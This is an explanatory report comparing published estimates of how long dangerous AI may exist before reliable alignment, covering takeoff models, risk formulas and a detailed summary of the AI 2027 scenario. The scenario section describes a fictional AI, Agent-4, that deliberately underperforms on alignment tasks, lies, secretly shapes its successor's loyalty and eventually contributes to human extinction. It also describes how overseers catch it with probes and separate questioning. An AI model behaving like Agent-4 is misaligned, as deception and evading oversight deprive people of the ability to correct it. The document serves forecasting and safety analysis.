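# How many years separate dangerous AI from reliable alignment or defence: the published estimates

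## What the estimates measure

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it could get away with doing otherwise. Much of the worry about AI catastrophe concerns a period when companies can build takeover-capable AI (AI able to seize control from humans if it tried) but nobody can yet align it reliably or defend against it. People disagree about whether this period will come and, if it does, how long it will last.

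The length matters because the risk accumulates. One company running one such system for a month might well avoid disaster. But if several companies in several countries run such systems for years, a chance of disaster that looks small for any one company in any one year can become large over the whole period.

Hardly anyone has directly estimated the number of years between dangerous AI and reliable alignment or defence. Forecasters and companies mostly publish related figures, such as how fast AI will improve once it does its own research or how far ahead the leading country is. Those figures are also in months or years, so they are easy to confuse.

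### The gap, the time available and the diffusion lag

Measuring any of this needs a starting point. The usual one is the automated coder, an AI that can do all the coding work of an AI company, because from then on AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. From that date, call the time that safety work would take to make takeover-capable AI reliably aligned the time needed, and the time until somebody builds takeover-capable AI the time available. If the safety work takes longer, the difference is the alignment gap:

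alignment gap = time needed − time available

Suppose safety work needs five years after the automated coder arrives, but takeover-capable AI takes only one. The gap is then four years. If governments or companies slow development so that takeover-capable AI takes six years instead, the gap closes, and safety work finishes a year before that AI arrives.

The two terms in the subtraction, the time available and the time needed, are not independent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that safety researchers get far more done with the help of today's models than they could a few years ago. If he is right, a slowdown that delays better models also delays some of that help, so the time needed grows along with the time available.

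The estimates also depend on how much effort goes into safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a lab that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers takeoff, the period from the automated coder to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Gan sets takeoff at 18 months and takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. The final model's danger would be about 57 times Gan's limit, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. That takes at least 17 months if the lab puts all its computing power into safety. At the 5 percent share that Gan assumes for ordinary times, the same arithmetic gives about 47 months, which is 29 months longer than takeoff. A lab that put everything into safety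 would make no capability progress, so any real lab falls somewhere in between. Both figures rest on the same assumption about how hard alignment is.

That assumption is the weak point because, as Gan says, nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The scenario's figures show what follows if the AI Futures Project's judgments are right.

The diffusion lag is a different interval. It starts when the first system with some capability appears and ends when a given class of other actors, such as a rival company or anyone with a good graphics card, has that capability too. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" because society can use it to prepare. Her examples of preparation include helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their cybersecurity, screening orders for synthetic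 DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. This is mostly not alignment work. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues for this kind of work as a complement to modifying what AI systems can do.

For the leading lab or country, the diffusion lag to the nearest rival is its lead time, meaning how long it can slow down without being overtaken. Lead time can itself be defined in more than one way. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

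### Time to work and time exposed

A longer takeoff lowers the risk, other things equal, because it leaves more time for safety work. A longer lead does too, if the leader spends it on safety. A longer alignment gap raises the risk because it extends the period in which dangerous AI exists without reliable alignment. An estimate of two years can therefore be reassuring or worrying, depending on which interval it measures. Amodei argues that slowing down could give a year or two for alignment and testing, and more years would be better. For somebody who expects reliable alignment to come two years after takeover-capable AI, those are years of danger, and fewer would be better. Toner observes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster often runs on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Defenders can use that delay to prepare, so a longer one would be better.

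People who want to slow AI down want more time for safety work. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, lists "buy time" as the first principle of his plan. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a related model of several labs to estimate the effect of slowing down. In the model, three racing labs complete takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while a common rule on research would extend takeoff to 69 months and reduce that chance to about 4 percent.

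But a slower takeoff also leaves more months in which something can go wrong, and it isn't obvious that the extra learning always outweighs that risk. Both of Gan's papers use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from models that already exist, and it builds up with every month they stay in use. Step hazard comes from training the next, stronger model, which may behave in ways its developers did not foresee. It builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state hazard but also gives safety research more time to reduce both hazards.

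In some hypothetical cases, delay only hurts. Gan shows that if every month at the frontier carried the same underlying danger and the development steps themselves carried none, slower development would add months of exposure even with safety research going on throughout.

In Gan's main scenario, delay can reduce the total risk because the early models are barely dangerous. If a lab pauses for a year when it reaches the automated coder, the state hazard, or risk from the waiting itself, is just under 2 percent. What the lab learns during that year cuts the risk of the takeoff that follows from 75 percent to about 39, for a total of 40 percent. On the same assumptions, state hazard rises so much by the end of takeoff that pausing for a single month would carry a risk of over 40 percent.

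An estimate that a policy adds two years is incomplete without an estimate of how capable AI will be during those years. If AI capable of takeover does not exist yet, the policy has lengthened the time available before it does. If it already exists, the two years fall within the gap between dangerous AI and reliable alignment or defence, and the policy could either end that gap sooner or prolong it.

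### From years to a probability

Turning exposure into risk takes a hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that one actor with dangerous AI causes a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The unit of exposure is the actor-year, one actor holding dangerous, unaligned AI for one year. With a constant hazard rate, the cumulative risk (the probability of at least one catastrophe over the whole period) is

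cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−hazard rate × actor-years)

For a single actor with a hazard rate of 0.01 a month, a year of exposure gives 0.12 in the exponent and a risk of about 11 percent. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a limit close to this rate as an example of a legal rule, under which companies must incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month. Three companies, each with a rate of 0.01 for a year, would accumulate three actor-years of exposure and a joint risk of about 30 percent.

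Under the formula, a shorter diffusion lag also raises the risk from the same alignment gap. Take the four-year gap from the earlier example and an invented hazard rate of 0.02 per actor-year. If the leader is alone for all four years, there are four actor-years and the risk is about 8 percent. If four others catch up after one year, each is exposed for three years, the total is 16 actor-years, and the risk is about 27 percent. If they catch up after three years instead, the total is eight actor-years and the risk is about 15 percent.

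Multiplying a rate by actor-years assumes that each new actor adds its own danger and that all actors are equally dangerous. In one version of Gan's calculation, the industry's total hazard for a given research effort stays the same however many labs there are. In another, each lab's frontier carries its own fixed hazard, so total risk rises with the number of labs. The actor-year calculation follows the second version. It may also understate the danger from latecomers, who could be more careless than the leader.

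A deeper disagreement is over whether the danger builds up with time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, an essay from 2022, treats the creation of superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans in practically every field) as a single risky event that either ends in catastrophe or produces an aligned superintelligence, which can remove most other risks. On this view, a gap of four years need not be worse than a gap of four months, because the risk depends on how far safety work has progressed when someone creates superintelligence. The length of the gap matters only if people delay creating it, because it is then how long they would have to wait.

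### "Dangerous" and "safe enough"

The word "dangerous" has at least two meanings in these estimates. In the misalignment estimates, it usually means AI capable of takeover. Toner means AI that would help a novice to hack a power grid or engineer smallpox, and she says her argument does not extend to AI takeover, because humanity has long experience with people misusing new tools but none with machines more capable than itself. A perfectly aligned model that does what its user wants is no protection if the user wants to engineer smallpox. For misuse, the period of danger ends when defences are good enough, and solving alignment could do little to shorten it.

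How fast the danger spreads also depends on whether it comes from a fixed capability or from the most advanced AI at the time. Once a capability has been reached, it gets cheaper every year, so restricting access to it becomes harder. Staying at the frontier, however, gets more expensive. The time hacking tools take to spread is therefore poor evidence about how soon a second country could build the most capable AI in the world.

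The end of the period is defined even more vaguely than the start. Authors write of "robust" or "reliable" alignment but rarely say what failure rate they would accept. The 2022 essay is an exception, suggesting that the problem be counted as solved when the risk from creating superintelligence falls to something like 1 in 1,000. Gan caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, a risk of nearly 5 percent in one month, or about 45 percent if it lasted a year. That is tolerable in the model partly because Gan assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does. Labs could declare success much earlier under Gan's standard than under the essay's.

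How much the standard matters depends on how alignment research progresses. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* starts from a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if superintelligence had arrived in 2022 and guesses that each year of research removes about one percentage point, so eliminating the risk would take 50 years. At that constant rate, reaching a far laxer standard of 5 percent would still take 45 years, so the choice of standard hardly matters. A reviewer objected that cutting the risk from 50 percent to 49 was unlikely to take as long as cutting it from 2 to 1. The author replied that a growing number of researchers and experiments on models increasingly similar to superintelligence would offset the diminishing returns, but granted that returns might diminish too fast for this.

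If the reviewer is right, each year removes a fiftieth of the remaining risk. The first year still lowers the risk by one percentage point, but reaching 5 percent takes about 114 years, and reaching 1 in 1,000 takes over 300.

### Explicit and implicit estimates

That essay's fifty years is a rare explicit estimate, but it measures only the time needed, counted from 2022. Calculating the gap also requires an estimate of the time available. The essay cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the crowd at the time gave artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as humans across a wide range of tasks) a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2041. That would leave 19 of the fifty years needed, a gap of 31 years. This figure is implicit, since the essay doesn't state it, and it holds only if general intelligence is enough for takeover and the median forecast can be treated as the arrival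 date.

Most of the available figures are of this kind. Deriving one from a source means finding when its authors expect dangerous AI to arrive and when they expect the safety work to be done, moving both dates to a common starting point, and subtracting. Often one of the two dates is missing. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, for instance, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The ten years measure how much time the plan would add, which may differ from how much extra time its authors think alignment needs. *AI 2040* recommends the delay, and a recommended delay may include a margin for error or be limited to what governments might accept. The ten years are an upper limit on the extra time needed only if its authors also believe that the work would be finished by 2040.

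Risk figures can be interpreted in a similar way by running the formula backwards. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe over an 18-month takeoff with three companies corresponds to an average hazard rate of about 0.31 per actor-year, roughly fifteen times the 0.02 in the example above. But the risk is not spread evenly in Gan's version, where three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

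## Estimates from takeoff models

Most published estimates of the time available come from takeoff models, which predict how fast AI will improve once it does much of the work of improving AI. Economists and forecasters take the equations for these models from research on economic growth. Alignment rarely appears in the equations, so the models estimate at most the time available, and calculating the gap also requires an estimate of how long alignment will take.

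### Davidson's compute-centric model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), an early formal model of takeoff, Tom Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. His unit is effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with the quality of the algorithms. An algorithm that halves the computing power needed for a given result counts the same as twice as many chips.

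In his Open Philanthropy report, Davidson's best guess was that the second AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. He then simulated how long the largest training run would take to grow by that factor, as investors put in more money and AI took over more of the research on chips and software. The median was about three years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which documents the simulation, gives a median of 3.6 years and a median date of 2045 for AI that could do all cognitive work.

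These figures cover only the period until AI can do everything a human professional can do at a desk, and takeover may require more capable AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises Davidson as predicting significantly superhuman AI within another year after that. If takeover requires significantly superhuman AI, the time available from the 20 percent mark would be three to four years.

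*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham, Lukas Althoff and colleagues, gives growth rates that allow a rough check of Davidson's three-year figure. The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and on one of the estimates the paper lists, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. Together, these trends make effective compute grow 12- to 15-fold a year. At that pace, a 10,000-fold increase takes about three and a half years, even if AI never speeds up its own development. Only a little acceleration would be needed to shorten that to three years.

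The factor of 10,000 is much harder to check. At the same growth rate, the gap would be under two years if 100 times as much effective compute were enough, and over five years if it took a million times as much.

### What software could do alone

Chip factories take years to build, but a developer can start using a better algorithm almost immediately. Davidson, in later work at Forethought, a research organisation, therefore studied how fast AI could improve through software alone, with the number of chips fixed. People in this debate call rapid improvement of this kind a software intelligence explosion.

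Whether AI software progress accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r = 1, doubling research effort doubles software efficiency, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then doubles again without any new people or chips, and progress continues at a steady pace. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is less than 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress slows down.

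Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, compares how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers working on it has grown. Software has probably improved faster, so r is probably above 1.

Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated the speed of such an explosion. Their model starts when AI can do all AI research and combines r with three other factors: how much that AI speeds up software progress at first, how far software can improve before it hits physical limits, and how much researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. In Forethought's summary, there is about a 60 percent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would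 compress more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including the contribution of new chips.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives an example of what years of progress might produce, based on a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If software became a million times more efficient, an AI company could go from 30,000 AIs at the level of top human experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million superintelligent ones at 120 times human speed.

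Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. When readers pressed the paper's author about the limits to software, the author agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation allowed for, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

Davidson and Eth are also among the 22 people who wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on 28 September. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are co-authors. Their calculation is simple enough to follow in full. Call the quality of AI software A, and assume that AI does all the research, so that research effort rises in proportion to A. Then

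growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how much harder discoveries become as software improves. The returns parameter r is λ divided by β. Averaged over three fields of AI research, historical estimates give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4.

With those values, each doubling of A takes 76 percent as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, which is the recent pace, and the first nine take about 17 months in total. By then, software is improving more than ten times as fast as it does now. At the recent pace, the same nine doublings would take over 40 months.

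The last steps are hard to believe because the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while a frontier training run can take three months or more. If the series continued, software would become infinitely good less than two months later. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equations break down in this limit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) points out more generally that growth can reach infinity only if the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Developers might avoid some of the training delay by improving one model repeatedly instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much that would help.

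The estimate of r is also uncertain. For two of the three fields, the 90 percent interval includes values below 1, and the widest interval runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to that growth, which would make the estimate of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements developers make after the initial training, which would make r too low.

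Researchers also need chips to run experiments, and an AI company can't copy its chips the way it copies its AIs. Chan and colleagues say that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. This obstacle mostly goes away if researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work at large scale.

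If the whole estimate is wrong, the most likely reason is its treatment of experiments, and AI companies hold most of the data that would settle the question.

### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the takeoff defined at the start, from automated coder to superintelligence. The model replaces the one behind the group's AI 2027 scenario and has three stages. AI first learns to do all the coding, then acquires research taste, the judgment to choose which experiments are worth running, and finally improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. Gan's 18-month takeoff also runs from automated coder to superintelligence.

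The new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because its developers now expect AI to speed up research less before that point. The date is very uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that one input can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That input sets whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. It is the best-known measure from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, but METR suspects that it is too poorly defined to settle the value of this input.

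A later start gives safety researchers up to 21 more years to work before takeoff begins, though it doesn't by itself make takeoff longer. Whatever they finish in those years reduces the time they need once takeoff starts.

### Evidence that the feedback is still too weak

All these models assume that AI which does AI research will speed up its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether this is already happening strongly enough to sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or chips. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

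return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

Each number is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1 percent. The return to research is set at 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The response of capability to algorithms is set at 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores into a single scale. The remaining number must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

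Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the actual figure has been around 9 percent per index point since coding agents came out. Compounded over ten points, 9 percent makes research about 2.4 times as productive, while 15 percent would make it about four times as productive.

The conclusion depends heavily on inputs that nobody outside the companies can observe. One estimate in the paper's survey of the evidence is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If so, and with research effort still tripling, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent and the feedback would already be strong enough. But research effort may be growing faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six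 months. Estimates of how much AI helps are also rough. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic reported a gain of about fourfold for one of its models.

Chan and colleagues accept that the threshold has not been reached, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. This is consistent with their calculation, which starts only when AI does all the research. At that point, 1 percent better software means 1 percent more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that the same improvement currently adds about 0.6 percent. Multiplying 0.6 by the higher returns figure of 1.4 gives about 0.8, which is still below the threshold.

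A weak feedback loop doesn't imply a long wait either, because companies are still adding chips and researchers. The check above on Davidson's model gave three and a half years even with no feedback. For now, the evidence counts against a takeoff of a few months.

The same paper gives a better argument for expecting more time. AI may get very good at the narrow skills that speed up AI research, such as optimising code against a clear score, without improving as quickly at everything else. Takeover presumably also requires skills that are harder to practise and score. This rapid progress could even stall by itself. If AI nearly eliminates the resources needed for one half of the training process but can't improve the other half, the unimproved half soon accounts for nearly all the resources used.

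Stalled AI progress could restart if revenue from better AI pays for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic loop. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. That is slower than in the software-only models, which have to assume high returns to research to reach infinite growth with fixed chips.

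| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do 100% | About 3 years (median) |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI does all AI research | More than 3 years of progress made | Under 1 year (about 60% likely) |
| Chan and colleagues | AI does all AI research | Software improves ten times as fast | About 1.5 years, if r stays near 1.4 |
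| Davidson and colleagues | AI does all software research and 5% of other work | Growth becomes infinite | Within 6 years |

### What happens when safety work is added

None of these intervals ends when AI becomes capable of takeover, so reading the last column as the time available requires guessing at what point along the way AI becomes that dangerous. The bigger omission is that the models track software, chips, money and researchers but have no variable for how well anyone can align the resulting AI.

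A made-up example shows how much the gap can vary for the same takeoff, depending on how much AI speeds up safety research. Suppose alignment needs five years of work at today's pace, counted from the day AI does all AI research, and takeover-capable AI arrives 17 months after that day, when software progress reaches ten times its present speed. If AI doesn't help safety research at all, alignment comes about three and a half years after takeover-capable AI. If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, nearly three and a half years' worth of the work is done by the time takeover-capable AI arrives, and the rest takes two months at most.

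Chan and colleagues mention that AI could accelerate safety research, but they expect people to lose the expertise to spot problems as they do less of the research themselves. They expect AI to speed up defences more in some fields than in others. Cyber defences might keep pace with attacks because both are digital, while a vaccine still has to be manufactured and given to people one at a time.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, a 2022 essay by Stephen McAleese, presents one of the few models that give safety progress a rate. In this model, each year of research reduces the risk from AI by about one percentage point, but delay also prolongs humanity's exposure to other threats, most of which an aligned superintelligence would remove. At that rate of progress, waiting another year lowers the total risk as long as the other threats carry less than a 1 percent chance of existential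 catastrophe that year.

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the deaths that would occur during a delay. He takes a person-affecting stance, asking what is best for people who already exist. A safe superintelligence might prevent their deaths, so each year of delay means that more of them die. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

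A model of the trade-off much simpler than Bostrom's own makes this less surprising. It counts only how many people alive today live to see a safe superintelligence. It assumes that 1 percent of them die each year, that the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent, and that each year of safety work removes a fiftieth of the remaining risk. The expected number who live to see it is highest after a wait of about 20 years, when the risk is still one in three. After that, more people die during an extra year of waiting than the extra safety work can be expected to save.

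The best delay depends heavily on the assumed rates. If safety work halves the remaining risk every year, the best delay is about five years and the risk at launch is under 2 percent. Bostrom's model allows the rate of safety progress to differ between phases. For many parameter settings, he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, according to his abstract as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). That makes sense if safety researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study.

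Mortality matters as much. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might be right to wait 50 years for the risk to become minimal, because most people alive now could still expect to live that long. Five years at the current death rate and 45 at a tenth of it carry the same total risk of dying as nine and a half years at the current rate. Someone who also cares about future generations would want a longer delay even without the medicine, because extinction would deprive those generations of everything, while a delay would do them little harm. Bostrom cautions that judging which timeline is best overall would require weighing other important factors.

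In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so he is one of the existing people on whose behalf Bostrom argues, and he worries that AI may kill him before he turns 65.

Bostrom's pause would also be difficult in practice because it comes after AGI exists, when rivals may be close to building their own. To delay for five years, as in the simplified example, a developer would need an agreement with its competitors or a five-year lead. The AI Futures Project gives the leading country a lead of only about a year.

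## The AI 2027 scenario

The takeoff models leave out alignment, but a scenario that runs all the way to superintelligence has to cover what the AI wants and whether anybody finds out in time. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to keep up. The scenario, published in April 2025, has two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and one in which it slows down. Neither gives a figure for the alignment gap, but the dates are precise enough to derive one.

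### The implied gap

OpenBrain's model Agent-3 is the automated coder. Its successor, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human but is misaligned. It pursues success at tasks and progress in AI, and treats the company's rules as an obstacle to those goals. When the safety team becomes suspicious of Agent-4, a committee of executives and government officials votes on whether to keep using it.

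| Event | Date | Months after automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | March 2027 | 0 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 5 |
| Safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned | September 2027 | 6 |
| Committee votes to race or slow down | October 2027 | 7 |
| Race ending: superintelligence | December 2027 | 9 |
| Slowdown ending: aligned AI researcher (Safer-2) | January 2028 | 10 |
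| Slowdown ending: superintelligence (Safer-4) | April 2028 | 13 |

In the race ending, December 2027 is probably the last month when humans could plausibly keep control. If AI capable of takeover arrives then, the time available is nine months. In the slowdown ending, the time needed is ten months, so the gap is one month. If Agent-4 is already dangerous enough in September, as the most worried people at OpenBrain believe, the gap is four months.

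This subtraction has to take one date from each ending. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain holds superintelligence back until after Safer-2, so it has reliable alignment before it has superintelligence. For seven of the ten months, only about ten people in OpenBrain's secure project work on how to align superhuman AI. Once the committee decides to take the problem seriously, the work takes three months. By comparison, the figures in McAleese's 2022 essay imply a gap of 31 years.

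### How the endings differ

In the race ending, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 continues its main task of designing Agent-5 and secretly tries to make Agent-5 loyal to itself. Its tools for shaping an AI's goals are at first no better than the humans', but it has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, or about 1.5 million researcher-years a month. Its problem is also easier, because it can try designs that contain copies of itself. It succeeds by November. The humans never get an AI aligned to them, and in mid-2030 the AI that succeeds both Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart kills nearly everyone.

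Even in the bad ending, somebody solves an alignment problem within a month or two. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat alignment as a research problem that enough skilled labour can solve, and the endings differ in whom that labour serves.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain stops Agent-4's copies from sharing memories and brings in several dozen outside experts. They question the copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain then trains a weaker model, Safer-1, to reason in plain English. The company avoids rewarding the reasoning for looking nice, since that would teach the model to hide its thoughts. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot without somebody noticing. Researchers try different training methods, reading the model's reasoning to see which goals took hold, until they arrive at Safer-2. Safer-2 can oversee the next, less readable model,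 which designs a superintelligence.

### What the slowdown ending takes for granted

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do this alignment work without AI. In the scenario, AIs do most of the thinking and all of the coding. Safer-1 speeds up AI research about 20-fold, so three months would produce five years of ordinary progress. That may be enough if AI speeds up alignment research as much as it speeds up everything else. But Agent-3, an earlier AI in the scenario, is worse at alignment research than at making AI more capable, partly because alignment skills are inherently harder to train. If Safer-1 sped up alignment work only fivefold, the same five years of progress would take a year. Safer-2 would then arrive 19 months after the automated coder, and the gap would be ten months instead of one.

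OpenBrain also has to catch Agent-4 in time. The first clue is that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some alignment tasks, as though the model had been deliberately doing them badly. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover at odd moments. This evidence is inconclusive, and the vote to slow down passes six to four after a whistleblower has gone to the *New York Times*. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would catch such scheming. But in their scenario Agent-4 thinks in a form that humans can't read, which makes detection harder than it might be. They accept that the first AIs to automate research may still reason in mostly honest English, which would make the outlook considerably better.

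China's DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain when the committee votes. Safer-2, in January, is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so OpenBrain in effect makes no progress in capability for three months, and its lead is gone by December. The pause remains viable because OpenBrain gains computing power. The President uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. DeepCent has about a fifth as much, and American cyberattacks slow it by a further 25 percent, and later by 40.

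Even then, only one side has aligned AI. DeepCent can't risk a pause, settles for an alignment method that seems good enough, and ends up with a misaligned superhuman AI. Safer-4, which is stronger, bargains with it and gives it a share of the resources in space. For several months, humanity's safety depends on an aligned AI staying stronger than an unaligned one. Nobody can be sure that Safer-4 is aligned, because AIs wrote most of the tests and safety case.

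Kokotajlo and colleagues say the slowdown ending is not a recommendation, though they do think slowing down was the better vote. They wrote the race ending first, as the more plausible story, and then asked what would most likely keep humans in control from the same starting point. In Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Thomas Larsen describes the group's later plan as spreading development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

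The slowdown ending had to keep humans in control, so its ten months are the time needed if alignment goes well. They are a poor guide to what the group expects. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the race ending as the only realistic path and says the slowdown contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". On that view, the one-month gap is close to a lower bound.

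### Why there are only two serious actors

China's lag depends heavily on theft. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. In February 2027 Chinese spies copy Agent-2 out of OpenBrain's data centres in under two hours, and by August the lag has shrunk to two months, even though DeepCent advances at only half OpenBrain's pace. OpenBrain then closes most of its fast outside connections, so a similar theft would take more than three months, and in the race ending the lag widens again to three months. If China had stayed six months behind, OpenBrain could have paused for three months and kept its lead.

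Russia tries to steal the same model and fails. The other American companies start three to nine months behind, and in July 2027 they release systems approaching what OpenBrain had in January. Six months is a huge gap by then, because in September Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. OpenBrain also keeps its best models to itself and sells access to a smaller version of Agent-3. This smaller model could help terrorists design a bioweapon if its weights leaked, but OpenBrain runs it on its own servers.

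Open-weight models, which anyone can download, match OpenBrain's late-2025 system within months and then play no further part in the scenario. This is believable partly because the takeoff is so short. If open-weight developers were a year behind the leader, they would publish an automated coder in March 2028, three months after superintelligence arrives in the scenario's race ending. In a two-year takeoff, the same lag would let anyone download an automated coder halfway through. A scenario with a slower takeoff therefore can't simply assume the same small number of actors.

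### Objections to the speed

During 2027, the scenario's AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything. This pace is a guess. In the appendices, Kokotajlo and colleagues call it roughly their median but think the change could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, co-author Lifland says the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He defends working through a specific story in detail even if that story is unlikely.

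AI 2027 already includes a large discount for a shortage of chips for experiments, which is a common objection to fast AI research. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the world's best coders working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. Since better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, overall progress only doubles. Getting from there to Agent-4's 50-fold speed-up requires AIs that are much better than people at choosing which experiments to run. If such research taste is hard to train, there is good reason to expect a slower takeoff.

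*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a reply by a sceptical reader, goes further and forecasts that AI will still not be meaningfully self-improving at the end of 2027. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, which is consistent with the forecast so far, though it could still prove wrong by the end of 2027.

### Reality against the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo conclude that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, though this varied widely by measure. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. A simple average of the individual predictions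 gives 75 percent, but Lifland and Kokotajlo trust that figure less because nearly half of the predictions concern computing power.

AI Futures Project's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was well behind the scenario's forecast. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed to the grade of 17 percent on this measure. One of the graders replied that it was low mainly because the group had revised its estimate of the size of the speed-up, more than its estimate of how fast the speed-up was growing. The group had written the scenario before METR published a trial in which open-source developers took longer with AI tools than without them. It now thinks that AI helped researchers about as much in late 2025 as it had once believed for the start of that year, a delay of most of a year.

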